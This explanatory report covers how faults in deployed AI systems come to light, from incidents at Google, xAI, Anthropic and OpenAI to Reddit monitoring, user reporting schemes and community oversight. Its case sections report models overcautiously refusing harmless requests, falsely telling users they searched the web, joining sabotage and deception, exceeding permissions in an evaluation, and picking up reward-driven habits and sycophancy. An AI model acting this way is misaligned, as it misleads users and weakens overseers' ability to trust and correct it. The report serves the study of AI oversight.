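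### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for generating pictures of people, and paused it three weeks later. The feature had given some historical figures the wrong race, and critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures, and to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. But the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. Over time, the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless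 requests. Raghavan did not say what tests the feature had passed, but he promised extensive testing before Google turned it back on.

A user test would very probably have caught the historical errors, because anyone who asked for a scene from the past could see them in the picture. If one request in 50 asked for such a scene and the feature got all of them wrong, 150 ordinary requests would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault. But Google's staff could have found it the same way, so the case supports letting people use a system freely more than recruiting outsiders to do so. Testers might have missed the excessive caution if it developed only after the test.

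### Grok's sixteen hours

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update to software that runs before a request reaches the language model. The update was active for 16 hours, according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI said an outdated instruction had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

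Users noticed the fault first. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that xAI started removing posts by Grok after users complained. *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the company thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it to correct the model quickly. Grok's answers were public, so anyone could see and share them. The same fault in a private chatbot might have taken much longer to discover.

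The company's explanation may be incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, before the offensive posts, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). The Decoder found that the corrected instructions still encouraged such claims if Grok had good evidence for them. Part of what critics saw as the fault was therefore deliberate, and a test might not have led xAI to change it.

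xAI explained the cause of the posts, but not how it had tested the update. Testers who asked Grok about recipes would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the fault depended on the posts it was answering. Testers who let it join real arguments on X would have had a good chance of finding it, and so would a professional red team. In either case, xAI would have had to hold back the update until people had tried it.

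### Three faults in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, programmers complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anthropic eventually identified three separate causes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

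| Change | Released | Corrected | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly less intelligent answers, much shorter waits |
| Software bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Nothing wrong in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | No decline during several weeks of internal testing |

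A user test could have helped with the first change, since Anthropic knew about the trade-off but misjudged which side its customers would prefer. The test would have had to ask customers what they preferred, because most kept the new default even when the company made the setting more visible, and someone looking only at usage data could have concluded that they were satisfied.

The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A usability test of 45 minutes' steady work would have missed it. A week-long field test would have been more likely to catch it, because people stop for lunch and come back to the same task. Anthropic's staff used the tool for their own work, but two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them a display change that hid it in most sessions. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same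 version as the public.

Better offline tests were enough to catch the third fault. When Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction. Few users could have detected so small a drop. Anthropic also found that its newer model, Opus 4.7, could spot the bug in the second change when it reviewed the faulty code with enough context, but Opus 4.6 could not. Automated review may therefore catch some future faults before any user sees them. Anthropic still credited users' reports with allowing it to identify and fix the problems.

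Some faults appear only after a system's release, so pre-release tests could not find them. In August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made some answers worse. A routine change later that month raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this bug and two others that overlapped with it. Users had started to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month, partly because it could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

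### Faults that ordinary users could not have found

Some failures are not visible to the user. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but told users it had searched the web. A user who received the right sum had no reason to doubt this claim, and discovering that it was false required comparing the answer with a record of the model's actions. OpenAI later studied this behavior, known as "calculator hacking", by replaying old conversations. The company concluded in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the replays would have revealed the problem before release.

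Other faults depend on instructions that ordinary users do not write. A business that builds a product on a model gives it a system prompt, which users may never see. Before releasing Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, to examine an early version. This version readily took part in sabotage and deception when its system prompt invited that kind of reasoning, according to passages from Anthropic's report in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*. While investigating a problem with harmful system prompts, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained them. It did not think this was the only cause, and had to make several changes to the training to reduce the problem.

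Faults can also occur inside a company, where the public has no access. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how its agents had behaved in a hacking incident, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic found an incident from January 2026 only when it examined records of its own tests that an earlier search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. More users would not have helped either investigation, because both required the companies' internal records.

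### Faults that developers caught

Developers publish reports called system cards with new models, describing some of the faults they found before release. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5, it found that some of the model's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 card that it had largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt on its own chat service, and that it was working on training changes for future models. Other companies that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so they would not automatically get the same fix.

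In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so much more capable than earlier models. It had also held the model back from some internal uses while staff tested it for 24 hours. These tests missed the most concerning behaviours, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card. Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development.

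Developers can turn a fault they missed in one model into a test for the next. After the hacking incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

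Testers also recognise a fault more easily when they have seen it before. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher suggested including the words "goblin" and "gremlin", and the check showed that the model's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". As in the GPT-4o update, a reward had encouraged behaviour its designers did not intend.

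Users had helped to reveal an earlier model's habit of mentioning goblins, and OpenAI employees noticed it immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool, before release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added an instruction to suppress the goblins.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

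Companies rarely publish the faults they catch, so public failures do not show how often developers' tests fail. Suppose that four faults become public in a year. The public would see the same four whether the developers' tests had caught 96 others (96% of all the faults) or only one other (20%).

These cases may also make users look better at finding faults than they are. Most became known because users noticed something, so faults that both the tests and the users missed are absent. Most complaints that turned out to be mistaken are also absent. A developer deciding how much attention to pay to users' reports would need to know how many reveal no fault, and the published explanations do not give that number.

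Even when the number of releases is known, the failure rate depends on whether one counts every update that had a fault or only those that caused enough of an outcry for the company to act. OpenAI withdrew one of its five major updates to GPT-4o, which suggests a failure rate of one in five. But Altman thought at least two had been too sycophantic, which would make the rate at least two in five.

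Companies also differ in how much they disclose, so one that explains its mistakes openly may appear to make more of them. Anthropic said it shared more technical detail than usual about the bugs of August 2025. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared and whether they had seen test material during training.

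Developers could provide better evidence by listing, before a release, the faults they will look for and publishing all the results afterwards. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.4 when it registered its replay forecasts before the release and checked them afterwards, whether or not anyone had complained. OpenAI identified only one new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations it studied from August 2025 to March 2026, the false claims about web searches. Users complained about GPT-5.1's overfamiliarity in those months, but that complaint did not count as a fault the method had missed because the company was searching only for new forms of misalignment.

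## Monitoring and collecting users' reports after release

A developer that searches its records only for particular faults can overlook complaints about anything else. Outsiders cannot read private conversations with a chatbot, but they can study users' public posts or ask users to report problems directly.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum opened one day after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 users wrote there between December 2022 and November 2025, leaving out deleted posts, very short ones and ones with fewer than two comments. The median user in the data posted once, and first-time posters wrote about half of each day's posts, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate the forum.

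The researchers used software to find topics in the posts instead of choosing them in advance. One program turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A second, called a sparse autoencoder, learned 128 recurring features from which it could approximately rebuild those numbers, using only four features per post. This limit makes each feature more likely to match a recognisable theme. A language model named the features, with labels such as "login problems". The researchers dropped 42 features that were too general, too rare, or about images and product releases. The language model then judged three times which of the other 86 applied to each post, and the researchers used the majority answer.

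For each topic, the researchers calculated its share of each day's posts, smoothed the result over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. They refitted the line to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a bend if it appeared in at least half. The lines for emotional support and for attachment to the chatbot both turned upward on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

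The posts about therapy and those about companionship came mostly from different people. Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 concerned both. Among posts about therapy alone, 20% described a positive impact of ChatGPT, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Posts about companionship alone were more than six times as likely as those about therapy alone to contain complaints that the product had recently got worse. A developer that treated emotional use as a single problem would miss these differences.

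### An alert in October 2024

The researchers found the upward turn by looking back over three years of posts. To see whether anyone could have noticed it at the time, they ran the posts in date order through their monitoring system, PuLSE, which used only the posts available up to each day.

PuLSE first checks whether its current topics still describe new posts well. If the error rises too far, it learns a new set of topics from all the posts so far, which happened three times in the study. It also checks whether any topic someone has chosen to watch is growing.

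The growth check works like a series of bets against the claim that a topic's share of the forum is no more than 1.05 times its past average. An imaginary stake grows on days when the share is above that limit and shrinks on other days. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake will ever reach 30 times its starting value is at most 1 in 30, so the system can run the check every day without the risk of a false alarm rising above that level. Someone who watches three topics and accepts a 10% overall chance of a false alarm would set the alarm threshold for each topic at 30 times the starting stake. With 64 topics, the threshold would be 640 times.

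When three topics were monitored, the alert for emotional reliance on AI "as therapist or confidant" came on 29 October 2024. Monitoring only that topic would have triggered the alert nine days earlier. Monitoring 64 topics would have delayed it until mid-December, which was still four months before the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

The choice of topic mattered much more than the number. PuLSE's first set of topics, learned from ChatGPT's first 16 weeks, already included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it never produced an alert, probably because it matched later posts poorly. A broader topic in the second set, "medical and psychological advice", produced alerts between late November 2024 and late May 2025, depending on the settings. The researchers also picked the therapy topics by hand, when they already knew that emotional reliance had become important.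 Staff watching all 64 topics in 2024 would have had to decide which alerts to investigate. For example, posts thanking ChatGPT would have set one off at about the same time.

#### What OpenAI already knew

Dai and colleagues write that the alert would have come months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect on users. However, their timeline shows that the company had recognised the risk. OpenAI's August 2024 report on GPT-4o included about 300 words on emotional reliance and noted that some people's language suggested they were forming a connection with the model. In March 2025 the company released results from its four-week trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* acknowledged that people might use the chatbot in place of human relationships, although it was not designed for that.

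The Reddit study does not cover what OpenAI knew. In August 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company had been "closely tracking" such use for about a year, which would mean the tracking began before PuLSE's alert. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in March 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Both accounts could be true, since a company can study emotional use in general without looking for people in crisis. OpenAI might therefore have learned little about the general trend from the alert, but it would have given outsiders more evidence than the personal stories they had in late 2024.

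### Why posts and messages give different pictures

In September 2025, OpenAI's economics team reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social-emotional issues. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, this figure covers relationships and personal reflection, while games and role-play account for another 0.4%. People were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so 1.9% would be about 47 million a day.

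The share of messages that are emotional does not show how many people sent them or how much the conversations matter to those people. If 19 messages in 1,000 are emotional, 19 people may have sent one each, or one person may have sent them all in one night. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 406 of these posts, or 30.5%, involved emotional use. That percentage overstates how common emotional use is, because people who had lost a companion had an unusually strong reason to post.

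People post about what seems novel or upsetting, so the frequency of posts is a poor measure of use. Programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the forum's posts over the three years, probably because programmers had stopped finding ChatGPT's help remarkable or had moved to more specialised forums. Posts about emotional support could have increased partly because people became more willing to discuss it. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so even an accurate count of their experiences would not describe everyone who uses ChatGPT.

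The study does not prove that GPT-4o caused the increase. OpenAI introduced a memory feature in April 2024 and a more advanced voice mode in July, and either could have encouraged attachment. The fitted lines could not separate these effects well because they could bend only on the 12 chosen dates, and 13 May was the only one between 10 January and 30 July 2024. A change that began in April could therefore have appeared as a change in May.

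Even with a reliable trend, a developer would still have to decide what to do about it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the same forum in the second half of 2025. Some users found ChatGPT's flattery merely irritating, while others said it encouraged bad decisions or worsened their anxiety. But people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted an affirming answer. The researchers concluded that removing sycophancy entirely might be a mistake.

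### Aggregated individual reporting

A purpose-built reporting scheme could ask for details that a social media post leaves out, such as which version of the system someone was using and what happened afterwards. Dai and colleagues call their proposal for such a scheme aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

1. People who use a particular system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences that they think were harmful.
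2. The organisation running the scheme combines these reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. Certain findings lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or investigating further.

People who know a user can also report problems. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, describe a Reddit user whose friend, already mentally ill, became delusional over several months of using the chatbot. The friend sent people long AI-written texts about alternate realities and claimed that someone they both knew was a prophet. A person in that state is unlikely to report a fault, so a scheme that accepted reports only from account holders could miss some of the worst cases.

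#### Who could run it

A developer could run the scheme itself. The developer knows when it changed the system, can check its records for further evidence, and can fix the problems it finds. But it could also define the scheme too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret.

An organisation that has bought the system could collect reports from its own staff. A hospital, for instance, can't rewrite the software that takes notes during appointments, but it can warn doctors about the errors and press the supplier to correct them. An outside body, such as a government agency or a charity, would be more independent of the developer. However, it would know little beyond what people reported, and it might run out of money. Foundations pay for many outside audits, and some projects disappear, as the browser extension UberCheats did.

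#### Vaccines and aviation

The proposal draws on older reporting schemes, including the American vaccine database VAERS. Patients can report suspected side effects, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. Two federal health agencies investigate side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Safety specialists use such reports to find recurring problems that call for a change in procedure, since correcting one crew would not stop the next from making the same mistake.

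Collecting complaints is not enough to produce this kind of learning. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint in its public database to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics had found troubling patterns in that database, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from such patterns. They also knew of no widely used public scheme for AI systems that met all three of their conditions.

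AI would be harder to monitor than vaccines in some respects. A developer can change a chatbot overnight, so reports from March and April may describe different models under the same name. AI monitoring also has no equivalent of the doctor who sees the patient afterwards and has a duty to report.

### Testing whether one group suffers more harm

Suppose 4% of the people who use a welfare-benefits chatbot are carers. If carers suffered harm as often as everyone else and were equally likely to report it, they would file about 4% of the reports.

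Because some groups report more readily than others, the statistical method that Dai and colleagues published in 2025 sets a limit on differences in reporting. Let *b* be the largest plausible ratio between carers' reports per harmful incident and the average for all users. If carers' share of reports is at least *β* times their share of users, then:

carers' risk ÷ average risk ≥ *β* ÷ *b*

In the paper's example, *b* is 1.25 and *β* is 1.75, so the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The analyst would therefore test whether the carers' long-run share of reports is above 7% (1.75 × 4%).

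Carers' share of a small number of reports could exceed 7% by luck, so the method uses the same kind of betting as PuLSE. In a simplified version with a fixed bet, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.93 whenever a carer files a report, and multiplies it by 0.93 whenever anyone else does. If carers file 7% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.07 × 1.93 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 1. If they file 12%, the stake tends to grow.

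An analyst who watches 20 groups and accepts a 10% chance of at least one false alarm would flag the carers when their stake reached 200, which would take roughly 350 reports. If the analyst watched only carers, the threshold would be 10, and about 150 reports would be enough. Watching 20 times as many groups therefore takes only a little over twice as many reports. The published method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

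Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and tested whether any group filed more than twice its expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Researchers later confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis. The method can show which group reports a side effect unusually often only after someone suspects that side effect.

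They also used records of real mortgage decisions, with simulated reports from rejected applicants. In a simulation where financially healthier applicants were more likely to report, the test needed an average of 638 reports when it looked for groups filing at least 1.2 times their expected share. With a threshold of 1.8 times, it needed more than 16,000. A scheme with few reports may therefore detect only large differences, or differences affecting large groups.

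The analyst must also know each group's share of users. A welfare office could work this out from its applications, but a chatbot company may not know which of its users are carers, and an outside body probably would not either. The result also depends on how likely the analyst assumes each group is to report harm. If carers were 75% more likely than average to report a harmful incident, a 7% share of reports would be no evidence that they faced extra risk.

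### Incident databases, flaw reports and chat logs

Several other ways of learning from released systems already exist, but they collect different evidence.

| Method | What it collects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Mostly news events involving many different AI systems | Ordinary failures that never make the news |
| Flaw disclosure | A documented fault, with instructions for reproducing it | How many people the fault has harmed |
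| Analysis of chat logs | Conversations, whether or not anyone complained | What happened after the conversation |
| Aggregated individual reporting | Experiences that people considered harmful | Harm that nobody recognised or reported |

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while a monitor run by the OECD scans news headlines. One entry in the database concerns New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Other cities can learn about the practice from such an entry, but it does not show how often the software misidentifies people. Counting the entries would not show this either, because the count depends on what journalists choose to cover.

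Flaw disclosure comes from computer security, where researchers tell a company about a weakness so the company can fix it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal by 34 authors to extend the practice to a wider range of AI faults. A researcher would fill in a standard form identifying the system, the time, the fault, the policy it violates, and the steps to reproduce it. If the fault concerned the model's answers, the researcher would also measure how often relevant prompts produced it.

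Many companies offer only an email address for reports, and their terms of service may discourage researchers from testing. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. They also propose a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company likely to be affected, because similar models often share faults. The centre would have to time publication carefully, since publishing a fault before every affected company had fixed it could help attackers.

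Flaw disclosure works well for faults that a skilled person can demonstrate on demand. Aggregated individual reporting is better for patterns that no single user can demonstrate, such as a system giving carers worse advice than it gives other people. A scheme could combine the two by asking a researcher to reproduce a fault once enough users have reported it.

Developers hold the conversations, so they can search much further than either method allows. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar chats with Claude and has Claude describe each group, which can reveal uses that nobody expected. It also covers people who would never file a report. But a group of chats about divorce does not show whether the advice was good. A few detailed reports from divorced users could help Anthropic decide what to look for in the much larger collection of chats.

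### When reports arrive after the harm

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they usually work only after someone has been harmed. If one in 100 harmed people files a report, a test that needs 61 reports, as in the vaccine example, will raise an alert only after about 6,100 people have been harmed.

A staged release would not reduce that number by itself, because the 61 reports would just take longer to arrive with fewer users. But a developer can regularly ask a small group of testers about problems, which it can't easily do with millions of customers. If one harmed tester in five reported the problem, the alert would come after about 305 people had suffered harm. That would still be unacceptable for severe injuries, so reporting cannot replace testing before release.

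Reports can be more useful to people who use the next version. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025, a year after PuLSE would have raised an alert and two months after the release of GPT-5. An alert in October 2024 would have left time to build such a test before the GPT-4o updates of spring 2025, though nobody can know whether OpenAI would have used it.

Developers can also use ordinary conversations as tests without anyone filing a report, as OpenAI did when it replayed old ChatGPT conversations. However, OpenAI chose the categories of misbehaviour for those tests, so users' reports could add faults it had not thought to count.

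Suppose carers report that the benefits chatbot gives the wrong earnings limit. With their permission, the developer could rerun the reported conversations with the next model and have a benefits adviser check the replies. The developer should keep some of these conversations out of the model's training, or the model might learn the answers to those questions without improving on similar ones. It should also test the model on a random sample of carers' conversations, because past failures alone cannot show how often the new model will fail.

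This procedure works only if the fault shows up in a single reply. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone reporting that a model has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one". Each reply might look only slightly odd on its own, and the partner's later messages would depend on what the new model said. To test for this, the developer would need simulated users who could carry on a long conversation, or volunteers who used the new version for weeks while someone checked on them.

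Tests built only from complaints can also push a developer too far in one direction. If every test conversation came from someone who disliked ChatGPT's flattery, a colder model would score better, and the developer would get no warning of how people who relied on the old model's warmth might react. In the Reddit posts, many people said ChatGPT had helped them through a difficult time. Conversations from those users belong in the test too, with a clinician to judge whether the support they valued was also good for them.

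## Whether users' findings change what gets released

A developer can turn carers' complaints about a benefits chatbot into a test for its next model. But someone at the company has to decide to build the test, and someone has to hold the model back if the model fails. Interviews with company staff and public agencies' records show what can happen to users' findings when these decisions are made.

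### Inside technology companies

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people from nine technology companies who had all asked users to help find harmful behaviour in AI products. Eight worked for companies with more than 25,000 employees. Eleven also sketched the report they would like to get from a user audit and commented on two deliberately extreme procedures, one in which the developer chose what to audit, who would do it and how, and another in which users ran the whole audit and the company saw only the results.

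Users' findings changed some products. One small company was building a model to predict who would donate to a client institution. When its staff talked to past donors from minority backgrounds, they realised their database mostly described rich white people, and they redefined the problem the model was meant to solve. Other participants used what users told them to win arguments with colleagues. One technical lead said users' bad experiences moved business managers far more than graphs of a model's unfairness did.

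In these cases, users' findings changed the product because an employee argued for them. Three of the 12 did this on their own initiative, outside their official duties. If that employee leaves or loses the argument, there may be nobody else in the company to press for a fix.

All 12 participants said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. One, who worked on language software for marginalised communities, could not say what percentage of users disliked a feature and gave a more complicated account instead, which a product manager called distracting and counterproductive. Demanding percentages works against small groups. Another participant gave the example of a sentence that only "auditor number 39" found offensive. A company labelling ordinary training data would discard that answer as an error.

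A lack of data about a group can also keep a company from studying that group. The language specialist's data scientists wanted large-scale figures before they would approve studies with a new community, but none existed because the company had never counted those people among its users.

Eight participants said that companies fix the problems of some groups before those of others. One expected complaints from researchers at a major institute to take priority over the same complaint from a single community-college user, and attributed this to "yelling power". Another said that business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience. The Apple Card complaint got a quick response because a famous programmer started it.

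Six participants feared bad publicity. One had seen users look for the worst possible output and post it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. Another, whose company had begun user audits because of public pressure, said an audit report would be extremely useful if it went only to the company. Publicity is often the only pressure users can apply, so a company that insists on secrecy removes it. Deng and colleagues suggested borrowing a rule from computer security that gives the company a set period to fix a fault before the finder may publish it.

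The 12 interviewees were unusually committed to user audits, and the researchers suspected that other people had not taken part because they did not want to discuss their employers' flaws. Companies in general probably do less with users' findings than the interviewees' companies did. The interviews show why findings stall but do not show how many led to a fix.

### The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County

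In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its child-welfare hotline. The county's staff are the users, and the families are the affected community.

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents from three American cases, including eight official documents about this tool dating from 2014 to 2024. For each document, they noted who spoke, how it described the community's contribution, what reasons it gave for decisions and where community views appeared. They also looked for things people had said elsewhere that the document left out.

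The county says in its FAQ that community engagement is a priority and mentions six meetings about the project, but it does not report what anyone said at them. According to a separate evaluation, the county consulted its own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose records the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

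Brown and colleagues' 2019 research with affected families recorded a fundamental objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county had received, considered or rejected this objection. The ethics review focused on predictive accuracy and concluded that not using the most accurate measure would be ethically problematic. A later evaluation examined the tool's accuracy and racial disparities, but not whether poverty should count as risk.

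People responsible for the tool may have listened to the objection even though the documents do not answer it. Rhema Vaithianathan, the first author of the report on the tool's development, also co-wrote the 2019 research, so at least one person who helped build the tool knew of the objection. The research came out three years after the launch, so earlier documents could hardly have answered it, but the county's 2024 evaluation could have. A family reading these documents could not find out why the county had kept the tool as it was.

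Staff had more influence than families, though over individual decisions, not the design. H.-F. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the score alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up a call. Workers who used their own judgement alongside the score reduced it to 9%.

#### Detroit and Oakland

In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition got their objections on the record, but the city council still extended the contract for it in 2020. The police department had signed the contract in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. Residents and civil rights groups spoke against it at council hearings, and one organiser, Tawana Petty, said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember explained the extension by saying that victims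 of crime wanted every available tool, which did not address Petty's objection.

Detroit passed a law in 2021 requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The law lets the police proceed without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

Oakland went further. Before its city council approves any surveillance technology, it must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The police must then report on the technology every year. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's better result to four conditions: a power to refuse that exists before consultation starts, an oversight body independent of the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual checks.

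The Oakland commission only advises the council, which makes the decisions, so the affected public still has no veto. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested. People can do little with a legal right to review a system if they can't get the information the review requires.

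### Participation without influence

According to Pandey and Saxena, two 2022 papers, one by Sloane and colleagues and the other by Birhane and colleagues, argued more generally that consultation can make a decision look legitimate even when the people consulted never had the power to contest it. On this view, consultation without influence may be worse than no consultation, because the organisation can truthfully report that it held meetings, and critics then find it harder to say that it ignored the public.

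Consultation of this kind seems to be common. Delgado and colleagues (2023), cited by Pandey and Saxena, surveyed more than 80 papers and found that most projects used communities as sources of information without giving them any authority. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. People took part in evaluation in 57 of them, but Mushkani classified only six as participatory audits and three as co-governance. The catalogue favours projects that are easy to find online in English or German and leaves out user testing that gave people no influence over decisions, so these counts don't measure how common such projects are overall.

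The charge does not apply to every test in which participants have no vote. Participants in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots had no say over any release, but nobody presented their participation as public consent, and their results gave critics useful evidence. The danger arises when an organisation cites participation as a reason to trust its decision. Readers can then ask which decision would have been different if the participants had objected. The public record does not show this for the Allegheny tool.

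Pandey and Saxena blame the way agencies keep records. An agency decides in advance what its forms will count, such as attendance, comments and complaints about data security. A demand not to use the system fits none of these categories, so the agency either drops it or files it as one preference among many. Pandey and Saxena argue that better record-keeping alone would filter out the same objections more efficiently. Their three cases all come from American cities and counties with organised opposition. They invite critics to find, as a counterexample, a public AI system that a well-run design process made accountable to its community without any outside legal authority.

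### A ledger of complaints and tests

Some researchers have tried to design records that an organisation would find harder to ignore. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger", which links what people contributed to what the developer changed. Suppose residents notice that an image generator used in town planning leaves out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would handle their complaint as follows:

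1. The organisation records the complaint, the prompt that caused it, and the terms of the residents' consent and pay.
2. The developer records what it changed in response.
3. The complaint becomes a repeatable test, with a set of prompts and rules for scoring the pictures.
4. The developer runs this test on every new version, and the ledger keeps the results.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to pause the feature until the developer has fixed it and run the test again.

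Contributors could also earn credits when their test catches a fault in a later version, and the organisation might convert these credits into money. This would address the problem of one-off workshops, where a company can pay people for an afternoon and then use their work for years.

The third and fourth steps resemble how developers already turn a known fault into a routine test. The fifth would transfer some power, but only in an organisation that had agreed to honour the vouchers. A city could require this in its contract with a supplier, but a resident could not impose it on a company that had made no such agreement.

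Nobody has yet shown that the ledger works in practice. Mushkani checked that software could store sample entries in the proposed format, and compared the public documents of four urban projects with the ledger's requirements. Only one of the four stated how it paid participants, and none fully documented how particular contributions had led to particular changes. Mushkani also warns that a ledger could expose dissenters to surveillance and that organisations might fill in the fields without sharing any power.

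The ledger suits complaints that a developer can test. "The picture has no ramp" is easy to turn into a test, but "Do not score families for being poor" is harder. A tester could check whether a family's score rises when the only change is that the family receives public benefits, but the county might regard that rise as the tool working correctly. Somebody would still have to decide whether it was a failure. One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues similarly said that a developer-led audit looks for mistakes in a product, while some users may believe that the product should not exist.

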